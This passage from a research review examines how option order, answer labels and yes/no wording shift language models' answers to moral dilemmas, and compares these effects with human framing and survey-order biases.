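|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to file the report | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Always says "no" | No | No | No | No |
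| Always takes the last answer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rejects whatever the question proposes | No | No | No | No |

The *yes-no contrast* is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers over both questions in an approve-oppose pair. It runs from −1, if every answer is "no", to +1, if every answer is "yes". Someone with a consistent view says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions, so their contrast is zero whatever that view is.

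With "yes" printed first, a pull toward the word "yes" and a pull toward the first place both raise the contrast. With "no" printed first, the pull toward the first place lowers it. So:

contrast with "yes or no" = word + position

contrast with "no or yes" = word − position

Adding the two contrasts and halving the result gives the word effect, and subtracting them and halving gives the position effect. The position effect is also the order shift for "yes", so a value of −0.33 means that "yes" gets 33 percentage points fewer answers when it comes first. The last two columns of the table follow from these equations. All the models had thinking turned off or set to none:

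| Model | Contrast, "yes or no" | Word | Position | "Yes" answers when "yes" is first | "Yes" answers when "yes" is last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 5% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 13% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | 34% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | 36% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 46% | 51% |
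| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | 51% | 53% |

With the options in the usual "yes or no" order, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to about 95% of the questions, whether they asked if it approved or if it opposed. Most of this came from a preference for the word "no" rather than for its position. Haiku 4.5 leaned toward "no" nearly as strongly, but almost half of its lean came from "no" being listed second. In an audit that printed "no or yes" instead, Haiku would have looked almost perfectly balanced.

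The Sonnet 4.5 figures are less certain than the others because they use only sets of four matching questions in which every answer was readable, and just 43% of the model's sets qualified. Unreadable answers were most common when the question said "oppose" and "no" came first, so the excluded sets may not have been typical.

Of the 23 configurations, 11 showed a clear recency effect. Only the two Gemini models showed clear primacy, with shifts of 3 and 5 points. Haiku also showed the recency effect on ten further dilemmas, with an order shift of −32 points.

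Answering "no" to both questions can be coherent, because someone who feels neutral might neither approve nor oppose. Huang's best reply is that the bias follows the printed word. If neutrality were the cause, these models should also reject both proposals when they answer with A or B. But Haiku's tendency to reject almost disappeared with letters, and so did Sonnet 4.5's, although the Sonnet result covers only 11 dilemmas.

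### The position effect depends on the labels

To separate the answer word from the verdict it expresses, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. The instructions say, for example, that A means yes and B means no, or the reverse. Crossing this with the verb and the printed order gives eight versions of each question. Huang repeated the exercise with other pairs of labels, which also shows whether a model's position effect is stable:

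| Model, no thinking | Yes / no | A / B | 1 / 2 | + / − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.13 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Sonnet 4.6 favoured the last answer when the answers were words and the first when they were plus and minus signs. Sonnet 5 had almost no position effect with words but a large one with letters and numbers. Only Luna's position effect was much the same across answer formats. A single figure for "position bias" would be misleading for the other three models.

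Label effects also depend on which labels are used. Opus 5's pull toward one label was 0.32 with the letters A and B, 0.31 with the two signs, and only 0.01 with the numbers 1 and 2. This fits the idea that models prefer particular tokens. Changing the labels can therefore remove the label effect in one model and create one in another.

### A pull toward the verdict itself

The eight versions balance position, label and word. Half of the proposals ask whether the model approves of an action and half ask whether it opposes the same action, so a model with a consistent view should affirm half of them. Any remaining imbalance is *verdict attachment*, a pull toward affirming or rejecting whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6-Luna had the largest, at +0.42. With letters as labels, it affirmed about 71% of the proposals.

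The ordinary yes-no test had shown almost nothing wrong with Luna, with a contrast of −0.08, and changing the printed order would not have revealed the problem. Luna's verdict attachment was also +0.38 with the numbers 1 and 2 and +0.39 with plus and minus signs, so it was not due to the letters. With letters, verdict attachment was smaller in Sonnet 5 (+0.26) and GPT-5.4-mini (+0.22).

Luna affirms most proposals when it answers with letters but doesn't say "yes" to most of them, and the reason is not obvious. If the effects simply add up, Luna must also have a tendency to choose the word "no" that is about as strong as its tendency to affirm. Huang's tests with Chinese words for yes and no found no such tendency toward "no" in Luna, while its verdict attachment remained at +0.36. English words may have a different effect. Alternatively, translating a verdict into a code may itself change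 how the model answers, in which case verdict attachment would be less general than its name suggests.

In a further experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", so that "yes" meant one course in one version and the alternative in the other. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with 18 dilemmas. Its word effect in the ordinary yes-no questions grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The rewriting also increased the share of "no" answers from Haiku and Sonnet 4.5. Haiku's position effect stayed about the same, but Sonnet 4.5's fell by roughly half. These figures therefore depend on how the question is asked, and the +0.42 should not be treated as a fixed trait of Luna.

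### What reasoning changes

Reasoning made the largest biases smaller. With a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens, Haiku's yes-no contrast moved from −0.74 to −0.42 and its position effect from −0.33 to −0.15. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved from −0.91 to −0.22 and its position effect from −0.21 to −0.07. At maximum effort, Opus 5 had almost no bias of either kind.

Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none on 99.1%. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used only seven tokens. If a study found no difference between these settings, that would be very weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

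At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 typically used 656 tokens. Its position effect shrank from −0.13 without thinking to −0.02, while its word effect barely changed, from −0.15 to −0.16. Reasoning seems to have removed the position bias but not the word bias. Many of the maximum-effort answers were unreadable at first because the model put a full stop inside the bold type. Recovering them changes the word effect to −0.11 and leaves the position effect at −0.02.

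A change in the service over time is harder to rule out, and it could explain part of the apparent benefit of reasoning. Huang collected the maximum-effort answers about two weeks after the others, and the model's behaviour was changing that summer. Between June and August, a related measure of its order effect without thinking shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model's name had not changed and its yes-no contrast stayed at −0.27. Haiku's two configurations don't have this problem, since Huang collected their answers over the same three days.

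More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.4-mini's contrast was +0.01 with no reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort, so reasoning introduced a lean toward "yes". Reasoning barely changed Luna's contrast, which went from −0.08 to −0.07 and then −0.09, but it did affect Luna's other results. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, while its position effect in the yes-no questions grew slightly, from −0.05 to −0.08.

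## Does order only break ties, or does it overturn real preferences?

Order can break ties and overturn real preferences. It changes a choice when its effect is stronger than the opposing preference. In most of the current models that Huang tested on moral dilemmas, the order of "yes" and "no" could overturn only preferences that were close to ties, but in two models without reasoning it could overturn much stronger ones.

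Suppose a model must choose between reporting a friend for shoplifting and letting the friend off, and it picks whichever option comes first. On the *tie-breaking* reading, the model rates the two options about equally, so order decides. On the *distortion* reading, the model prefers one of them, perhaps reporting, but order makes it choose the other when that one comes first. The answers are the same in both cases. Tie-breaking is fairly harmless, but distortion leads to choices that are worse by the model's own standards.

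### Order matters most in close questions

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed an early version of the tie-breaking account, in which order changes an answer when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and is also biased toward certain positions. They tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on questions with correct answers, in subjects such as law, chemistry and algebra. For each test, they calculated how accurate a model would be if someone who knew the answers always chose the most helpful order, and if they always chose the least helpful one. For GPT-4, the gap was 13 percentage points on logical deduction, where it normally got 92% right, and 53 points on abstract algebra, where it normally got 57% right. The gap was generally larger on tests where the models made more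 errors.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's other evidence is weaker. InstructGPT was sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, as one would expect if these questions were hard to decide. But InstructGPT was sensitive to order on roughly 43% to 74% of questions overall, depending on the test, so much of this overlap could be chance. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. The models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions, but this means little without the figure for the other questions.

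A similar problem affects *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024). Swapping two options significantly changed GPT-4's answers on two tests where it scored about 64%, but not on two where it scored 78% and 94%. But the researchers swapped only wrong options, so a model that got most questions right had few answers that could change.

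The same pattern appears in choices without a correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias occurred mostly in choices between options the model valued similarly. In the self-driving car dilemmas, Llama 3.1 70B's choices were far less stable when the groups differed only in gender than when it chose between people and pets.

None of this rules out distortion. If order defeated weak but real preferences, flips would cluster in close questions too.

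*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that order effects are a strategy models have learned for expressing indifference. When a question forces a choice, always answering A could convey that neither option is better. The paper's main evidence is that its estimates of a model's preferences predicted new choices much better when it averaged the answers to both orders, which counts always answering A as a 50–50 split. But averaging would also help if order were distorting real preferences, because it cancels much of the distortion. A slight bias toward A would produce the same answers without any learned strategy, since nothing outweighs it when the options are equally good.

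### Measuring the preference separately

To tell whether order overturns a real preference, researchers need a measure of that preference that doesn't depend on option order. Huang got one by asking models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 versions of the question that varied the scale, the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". The stance, θ, is the average rating of one course minus that of the other, with ratings converted to run from 0 to 1. A stance of 0 is a tie, and a stance of 0.1 is a difference of one point on a ten-point scale.

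Huang then fitted a curve that predicts how often the model chooses the first of these courses:

*p*₊ = σ((θ + *m*) / *s*) when the answer supporting it comes first

*p*₋ = σ((θ − *m*) / *s*) when that answer comes last

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The *susceptibility*, *m*, is how far order pushes the model along the stance scale. It is positive for primacy and negative for recency. The *transition width*, *s*, is how gradually the model's choices change as its stance crosses a tie. A decisive model has a small *s* and chooses the course it rates higher almost every time, even when the difference is small.

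If a model with *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.1 is undecided about the shoplifting friend (θ = 0), it files the report with probability σ(1) = 0.73 when that answer comes first and σ(−1) = 0.27 when it comes last, a shift of 46 points. If it clearly favours filing the report (θ = 0.6), the probabilities are σ(7) = 0.999 and σ(5) = 0.993, so the same *m* produces a shift of only 0.6 points.

The next table shows the order shift for three models with the same susceptibility, *m* = 0.1:

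| Model | Tie (θ = 0) | Mild preference (θ = 0.2) | Clear preference (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very decisive (*s* = 0.02) | 99 points | 0.7 points | 0 points |
| Fairly decisive (*s* = 0.1) | 46 points | 22 points | 0.6 points |
| Hesitant (*s* = 0.4) | 12 points | 12 points | 7 points |

A study that used only dilemmas with clear preferences would find no order effect in the very decisive model and the largest effect in the hesitant one. A study that used only ties would find the opposite. A small average shift can therefore mean that a model is hard to influence or that few of the dilemmas were close for it.

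Gemini 3 Flash's average order shift was only about 3 points, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were near a tie for it, and the fitted curve implies a shift of about 18 points at an exact tie. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning showed almost no order effect even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near a tie for it, which is much better evidence that order has little influence on the model. Huang warns that failing to detect an effect, even here, doesn't prove that there is none.

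### How strong a preference can order defeat?

In the equations, order changes the more likely choice only if θ + *m* and θ − *m* have opposite signs, which happens when the stance is smaller in size than *m*. The transition width doesn't affect this. Order can therefore overturn a real preference, but only one weaker than the susceptibility.

In 21 of Huang's 23 configurations, the fitted susceptibility to order was below 0.1, or one point on a ten-point scale. Preferences that weak are hard to tell from ties, because a model's stance on the same dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 between versions of the rating question. It is therefore fair to describe the order effect in these configurations as tie-breaking.

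The exceptions were Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, which both favored the last answer, with estimates of 0.35 and 0.44. On one dilemma about assisted suicide, Haiku rated one course two points higher than the other on a ten-point scale. According to the fitted curve, it would choose that course about 81% of the time when the supporting answer came last, but 40% when it came first. Five of Haiku's 18 stances were weak enough for order to overturn them in this way. The Sonnet 4.5 estimate is less certain, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.97.

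With a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens, susceptibility to option order fell to 0.08 in Haiku and 0.06 in Sonnet 4.5. Both models also became more decisive, so order could overturn fewer of their preferences.

These fits cover only yes-or-no questions, and order could have a larger effect in other formats. Sonnet 5's position effect was much larger with letters than with words, so its low susceptibility in the fits may not hold for lettered options.

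### When order leads to the worse option

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, tested for distortion more directly. They distinguish three kinds of relation between two options, which they identify by asking a model to choose at two temperatures:

| Type | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | Same option in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
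| Fragile preference | Choice depends on order | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifference | Choice depends on order | Each option wins half the time |

Their example shows why the higher temperature helps. Suppose a model assigns values of 5 to option *a* and 5.1 to option *b*, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the first option (*a* by 5.2 to 5.1, or *b* by 5.3 to 5), which looks like a tie. Now suppose temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and +0.4 to the first option's value. The model then chooses *a* 62.5% of the time when *a* comes first, and *b* 87.5% of the time when *b* comes first. Over both orders, it chooses *b* 62.5% of the time, revealing a preference that didn't show at temperature 0.

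The researchers used this test on choices between résumés and between wall colours for a child's room. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on one pair of colours at each of four quality levels, which gave 12 cases. At temperature 0 the choice depended on the order, but at temperature 1 eight of the 12 cases showed a significant preference. In three of those eight, a result that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. In one pair of résumés, one was chosen 1.5 times as often as the other.

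Yin and colleagues conclude that order effects often reflect real distortion. Their results show that distortion happens, but not how common it is in choices generally, because they picked colour pairs whose order changed the choice at temperature 0. Their figure of eight out of 12 is therefore a share only of choices that flip.

The line between a fragile preference and indifference also depends on how many times researchers ask about each pair. Two options are unlikely to have exactly equal value to a model, so with enough repetitions almost every pair would show some preference. Yin and colleagues asked about each colour pair 100 times at temperature 1, enough to detect a split of roughly 60 to 40. They accept that the distinction matters little when the split is close to even. The size of the preferences that order overturns is therefore more informative than the number of fragile pairs.

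Researchers can't run the full test on some current models because, as Huang notes, the services for some reasoning models reject any temperature other than the default of 1. Researchers can still run the part of the test that reveals the preference, by asking the question many times in both orders at that temperature.

### Good options, bad options and moral choices

In Yin and colleagues' study, models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the last when both were poor. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first colour in the two better groups and the last in the two worse ones. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first only in the best group, and Llama 3 8B favoured the last only in the worst.

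The pattern seems to follow the model's preferences rather than particular colours. In English, GPT-4o-mini preferred blues and showed primacy for blues and recency for pastels. In Hebrew, it preferred pastels and showed primacy for pastels and recency for blues.

Yin and colleagues write that nobody has documented this shift in people. But the elaboration model predicts the same pattern for people reading the options, because extra thought about the first option helps it only if it is attractive. Yin and colleagues suggest a related explanation for language models: the model compares each option with an internal standard and exaggerates how far the option falls above or below it. Neither explanation easily accounts for their finding that some models favoured the middle of three options.

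Many moral dilemmas offer only bad options, so if the pattern carries over, models should tend to choose the last one. Oh and Demberg's self-driving car results give an order shift for five models. Four of them leaned toward the last option, two only slightly. This is weak support, because the study had no attractive options for comparison.

The distortion result would carry over to moral choices only if a model preferred one moral course to another by degrees, as it does with colours. If it applied a strict rule, such as never killing an innocent person, it might have no weak preference for order to overturn. Huang's ratings were spread over most of the scale, which suggests that models' moral stances do vary by degree.

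The model's preference would also have to be weaker than the effect of order. Yin and colleagues ensured this by choosing colour pairs that flipped, but a dilemma that is hard for people may not be close for a model. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort was near a tie on only five of the 18 dilemmas. The distortion would also have to persist in newer models, since Yin and colleagues ran this test on three models that are now old. Huang's fits for Haiku 4.5 are the best evidence that the distortion can happen in moral choices, but most other configurations were much less susceptible, which suggests that it is usually small.

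### Does a flip mean there is no moral view?

A model that changes its answer when the options are reordered may still have a moral view if it found the options nearly tied, because a person with firm values can also find two options equally bad. Frequent changes on dilemmas that the model otherwise treats as clear would be much stronger evidence that it lacks one.

Some results can't show whether order breaks ties or overturns real preferences. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) points out that an even split in a balanced test can come from indifference or from a *position lock*, in which an option's place in the list decides the answer. OLMo, which almost always chose Case 2, might have no preferences about whom to save, or only preferences too weak to overcome position. Distinguishing the two would require asking in a way that doesn't depend on the order of two options.

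Oh and Demberg took their models' unstable choices as evidence that the models could not do the required moral reasoning. Huang found a fairly stable stance behind answers that looked just as unstable. For the 21 configurations with data, the decisions that models stated in their own words had a median correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 with each of two measures, their ratings and their balanced yes-or-no answers. Even for Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, which leaned most strongly toward "no", the correlation between free-text decisions and ratings was 0.84. The comparison leaves out Haiku 4.5, the other model that was highly susceptible to order.

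A stable stance can also be unusual. Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured the sacrificial course in several dilemmas where the other models mostly opposed it. In one, its stance was +0.99, while the average for the others was −0.67. It also chose that course in free text and argued for it, so its unusual ratings were not produced by the rating scale.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because flips are evidence of how firmly a model holds a view but reveal little about how it reached that view. A model that had memorised a verdict for every dilemma would never flip, while a careful reasoner might flip when facing a tie. Huang's dilemmas are well known and may have been in the models' training data, and the paper cautions that consistent answers do not establish moral competence.

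### The same dispute about people

Philosophers have debated a similar question about human moral intuitions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that people's verdicts change with the wording of a case or the order in which they judge cases, although neither is morally relevant. When two verdicts on the same case conflict, at least one must be wrong, and people can't tell by introspection whether their own verdict would have changed. He concluded that people should not trust a moral intuition without independent support.

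In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replied that most moral judgments do not change when the framing changes. If so, any particular intuition would probably have stayed the same under a different framing, and framing effects alone are not a good reason to distrust intuitions in general. This argument is less reassuring for hard dilemmas, where people are more likely to find the options nearly equal.

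It is also hard to tell how many judgments change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that all earlier experiments had compared separate groups of people. Such comparisons, like split-ballot surveys, can't accurately show how many individuals would change their minds. They therefore tested four kinds of framing effect within the same people. They concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments, which is a narrower claim than saying that intuitions are generally unreliable. Participants may still have remembered their first answers, which could have hidden some changes.

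Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that stable verdicts would not settle the matter, because framing can change how strongly people hold them. Someone might condemn an action in both framings but be certain in one and hesitant in the other. Models show the same kind of change. On the dilemma where Haiku 4.5 most strongly favoured the course with better consequences, the fitted curve gives a 94% chance of choosing that course when the supporting answer comes last and 72% when it comes first. The model's usual verdict is the same in both orders, so counting flipped verdicts would not reveal the effect.

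The evidence in this dispute concerns wording and scenario order, so it doesn't show that option order makes human moral judgments unreliable. The small shifts in telephone polls give Sinnott-Armstrong's argument less support when applied to option order, although group averages can hide individual changes in those polls too.

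## Are models more sensitive than people when both get the same questions?

Some models are more sensitive than people, but the evidence is limited. Most studies that gave people and models the same questions changed something other than the order of the answers. The clearest comparison found a strong order effect in two models and no detectable effect in people. However, it swapped two characters in a story rather than the answer options, and the gap between models and people is much smaller when both results are measured in points on the rating scale.

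### A lean toward "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies, three of them with human participants. In the first, a representative US sample of 285 people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered the same 22 dilemmas. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger *omission bias*, the tendency to favour doing nothing, than people did.

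The second study, with 474 people, reworded the questions so that "yes" stood for different courses of action. For the shoplifting friend, one version might ask "Do you file the report?" and the other "Do you let your friend off?" Someone who would file the report should say yes to the first and no to the second. Most of the models leaned toward "no" in both versions, so their advice changed with the wording. People did not lean this way, although Dolan notes that the wording affected them somewhat. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and the models showed the same biases.

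This rewording changes the question but not the order of the answers, so it can't separate a bias toward the word "no" from a bias toward the second answer. In Huang's tests of newer models, position accounted for just under a quarter of Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer "no" and almost half of Haiku 4.5's. If "no" usually came second, part of the gap between models and people could therefore be an order effect.

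The result for people is not strong evidence about order either. If people see "yes" before "no", a slight preference for the last answer could cancel out a slight preference for the word "yes", and neither would show in the results.

### Swapping two characters

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated experiments that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji published on people in 2019. In one experiment, participants read that a man and a woman had each carved up a pig, and judged whether the man was more likely than the woman to be a butcher, less likely or equally likely. They then read that "Person X" thought the man was more likely, and rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this opinion was from 1 to 7. Other participants read about firefighters or construction workers. The human data came from 604 people, and GPT-4o and Claude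 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, gave 630 responses each at temperature 1.

Some participants saw the man first and others saw the woman first. The order made no significant difference to people's average ratings (*F* = 1.45, *p* = .229), but it significantly changed both models' ratings. Vitali and Banaji report the effect size as η² (eta squared), which here is roughly the share of the variation in ratings due to order, leaving aside the effects of profession. It was 0.002 for people, 0.116 for Claude and 0.269 for GPT-4o.

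These figures make GPT-4o look more than a hundred times as sensitive as people, mainly because its answers varied so little. In the butcher story, people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.60 points, GPT-4o's 0.44 and Claude's 0.14. The same shift accounts for a larger share of the variation when there is less variation in the first place. The published *F* values and standard deviations are enough to recover the approximate shift in points, assuming that half of each group saw each order:

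| Average effect of order | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| η² | 0.002 | 0.116 | 0.269 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Difference in points on the seven-point scale | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Measured in points, GPT-4o's answers shifted three to four times as much as people's, and Claude's shifted about twice as much. The human figure has a margin of error of about ±0.26 points, so Claude's average shift may be no larger than people's.

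The human result also doesn't rule out a small order effect. The telephone average of 2.19 percentage points is about 0.04 standard deviations when opinion is evenly divided, which would be about 0.07 points on this rating scale. A sample of 604 is far too small to detect a shift of that size.

The effect of order on the models varied sharply by profession, which is stronger evidence that they were more sensitive than people. The same statistics imply that GPT-4o's ratings differed between the two orders by at least 1.2 points in the construction-worker story, and Claude's by at least 0.9 points in the firefighter story. People's ratings differed by less than 0.4 points in every story.

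Each model's own answers also varied most in those stories. GPT-4o picked the man as the more likely construction worker in 44% of runs, and Claude picked the man as the more likely firefighter in 61%. In the other two stories, each model gave the same answer in at least 95% of runs. Order may have changed the model's own answer and, through it, the rating of Person X. That would fit the evidence that order matters most in close questions.

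A similar experiment about a doctor found no order effect in people or models. Both models always answered that the man and the woman were equally likely to be the doctor, and Claude gave Person X the lowest possible rating on all four items in 99.5% of runs. This left almost no room for order to change Claude's answers, so the result is not evidence that Claude resists order effects.

Some of the models' apparent order effect may be due to wording. In a later experiment in the same paper, putting the woman first also changed Person X's claim from the man being *more* likely to be a doctor to the woman being *less* likely. The stories about butchers and builders may have made the same change.

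Vitali and Banaji also varied the order of whole questions, a form of scenario order. Participants estimated the chance that someone who had performed surgery was a doctor rather than a nurse, either before or after estimating how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. The order affected people (*r* = .33), GPT-4o (*r* = .54) and Claude (*r* = .74). Claude had the largest effect size, although its median estimate moved only from 95% to 100%.

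### Survey questions

Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) found that language models mostly do not show the same response biases as people in surveys. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave several models questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of social, political and religious attitudes, and found a recency effect. They call the models' biases "human-like" in their title, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) also describes the results as mirroring human response biases.

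These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. People also favour later options, but mainly when they hear a choice between unrelated options. Most World Values Survey questions use rating scales, where people tend to favour the start of the scale, even in interviews. A model that favours the end of a rating scale is biased by position, as people are, but in the opposite direction.

Another study, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), reordered the options for models but didn't test people's sensitivity to order. It gave short descriptions of people and situations to eleven models and to roughly 500 people for each of four tasks, one of which was judging whether a worker's wage was fair. The models rated every description with the scale's labels in their original order and again in reverse, while the numbers stayed in place. This precaution against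 position bias makes the models' average ratings more trustworthy.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 moral scenarios from earlier studies of 1,675 Iranians who spoke Persian and English. The human answers came from those studies, so reordering the options for the models could show only whether the models' answers are stable, not whether people's answers are more stable.

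Their version of the trolley problem listed pushing the stranger as A, flipping the switch as B and taking no action as C, so a respondent who tended to pick the last option would seem reluctant to act. Similarly, whenever "no" means doing nothing and comes after "yes", a recency effect can be mistaken for omission bias in people or models.

### Why the same question is not the same test

A survey result averages over many people, whose pulls can cancel, while a single model may repeat the same pull in every run.

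Answers from many runs of one model don't go together in the way that answers from many people do. Libovický treated each run as a separate respondent and looked at which answers went together. In people, for example, support for a stronger role for religion in society may go with the view that mothers of young children should stay at home. On Libovický's measure, the patterns in different countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, while four models were 1.17 to 2.13 from the US pattern, depending on the model and how it answered. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) used instructions or extra training to make a model answer like members of particular groups, but it still didn't reproduce the human pattern.

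The same susceptibility to order can also produce a much larger shift in a nearly undecided model than in a divided public. Suppose people's leanings about the shoplifting friend range evenly from −1, firmly in favour of letting the friend off, to +1, firmly in favour of filing a report, and that everyone's leaning moves 0.1 towards whichever option comes last. Order then decides the answer only for the tenth of people whose leaning is weaker than 0.1, so the order shift is −10 points. A model with the same susceptibility and a leaning of 0.05 would choose the last option every time, an order shift of −100 points. It would look ten times as sensitive as people only because its leaning was weak enough for order to change its answer, while most people's leanings were too strong.

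Averaging a model's results over many dilemmas reduces this problem if its leanings are spread about as widely as people's. Huang's 18 dilemmas come reasonably close to meeting this condition, so the results give a rough comparison on a common scale:

| Respondents | Order shift (points) | Relative to telephone average |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone respondents, average of 548 questions | −2.19 | 1 |
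| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | −2 | About the same |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −21 | About 10 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −33 | About 15 times |

The eight models that Huang tested without reasoning shifted by about −11 points on average, so their shifts did not cancel out the way people's might. However, this comparison is between written moral dilemmas and spoken questions that were mostly about politics.

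Satisficing theory predicts recency effects when people hear the options and primacy effects when they read them. If people who read Huang's dilemmas showed a small primacy effect, most of the models would differ from them in direction as well as size. The models may therefore look more human when compared with telephone respondents than they would when compared with readers.

Model studies can also usually detect smaller order effects than human studies can. Human studies usually show each person one version of a question, while model studies can show every item in both orders, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* did, and easily repeat each question. The order shift of +2.1 points in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* is well established for its models, but a survey that asked each person one question would need about 9,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a shift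 that small. A comparison based only on whether each effect is statistically significant will therefore tend to find order effects in models and none in people.

Researchers often have to change the format for models as well. Vitali and Banaji gave models a fixed reply template because they can't use sliders or text boxes, and Weeber and colleagues told models to answer with only a number. Models tend to show their largest order effects when they must answer briefly, so these changes could widen the gap between models and people.

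### An exaggerated human bias, or a different one?

One reason to think models amplify a human bias is that the effects often point the same way in models and people. Telephone respondents favour the last option, and so do many of the models in Huang's tests and those in the study by Rupprecht and colleagues. Models learn from human writing, and developers often train them further on people's ratings of their replies, so they could pick up a weak human habit and apply it more uniformly than people do. Omission bias seems to fit this pattern, since people have it and Cheung and colleagues found more of it in models.

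The fourth study by Cheung and colleagues weakens this explanation for the lean toward "no". It compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. If models simply absorbed these biases from human writing or behaviour, the other two should have shown them too. People's ratings could still be the source, because chatbot training often uses them, but people may prefer cautious replies from a chatbot without being biased toward "no" in their own decisions.

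The yes-no bias is also the best evidence that models have a bias that people don't. Cheung told 404 Media that it was surprising because humans don't show it. Survey researchers usually find the opposite in people, a tendency to agree or say "yes" whatever the question, called *acquiescence*. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for acquiescence in five models and instead found a bias toward "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B answers with "yes" and "no" increased negative answers by 31% to 203%. Some of this could be recency, since "no" usually comes second.

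The causes of order effects in people also seem to apply poorly to models. People tire during long interviews, forget options they have heard and save effort when they don't care about the answer. If each question starts a new conversation, a model can't tire from earlier questions, and its input contains the whole list of options when it answers.

Even so, the effects in models and people have some features in common. Reasoning reduced the largest order effects in Huang's tests, much as people with more education showed less recency in telephone surveys. Yin and colleagues' pattern with good and poor options also fits the elaboration model of human readers. These similarities need not have the same cause, since any respondent who compares two options imperfectly will be easier to influence when the options are close.

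The evidence suggests that the gap between models and people depends on the model and the question format. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheung and colleagues, describes GPT-4o as an exception to the lean toward "no", but it had the largest order effect in Vitali and Banaji's stories. In Huang's tests, changing the answer labels could reverse Sonnet 4.6's order effect. The average shift in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* was almost the same size as the average for telephone surveys, but in the opposite direction. Format matters for people too, since a quality could gain 17 points when it was near the top of the printed card.

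Even so, the most extreme models were far more sensitive to order than people were in any of the human experiments. OLMo chose the second outcome in 99% of the self-driving car dilemmas, and GPT-3.5 reversed its political orientation almost every time the scale was reversed.

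## What does counterbalancing correct, and what does it leave?

Counterbalancing stops option order from favouring one course of action across a whole set of answers. It can also show which way a model leans on a single dilemma, but only if the model's answers vary enough for the lean to appear. It doesn't remove a bias toward the word "no" or toward affirming whatever the question proposes. A balanced total can also hide many answers that changed with the order.

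### Random orders for people, both orders for models

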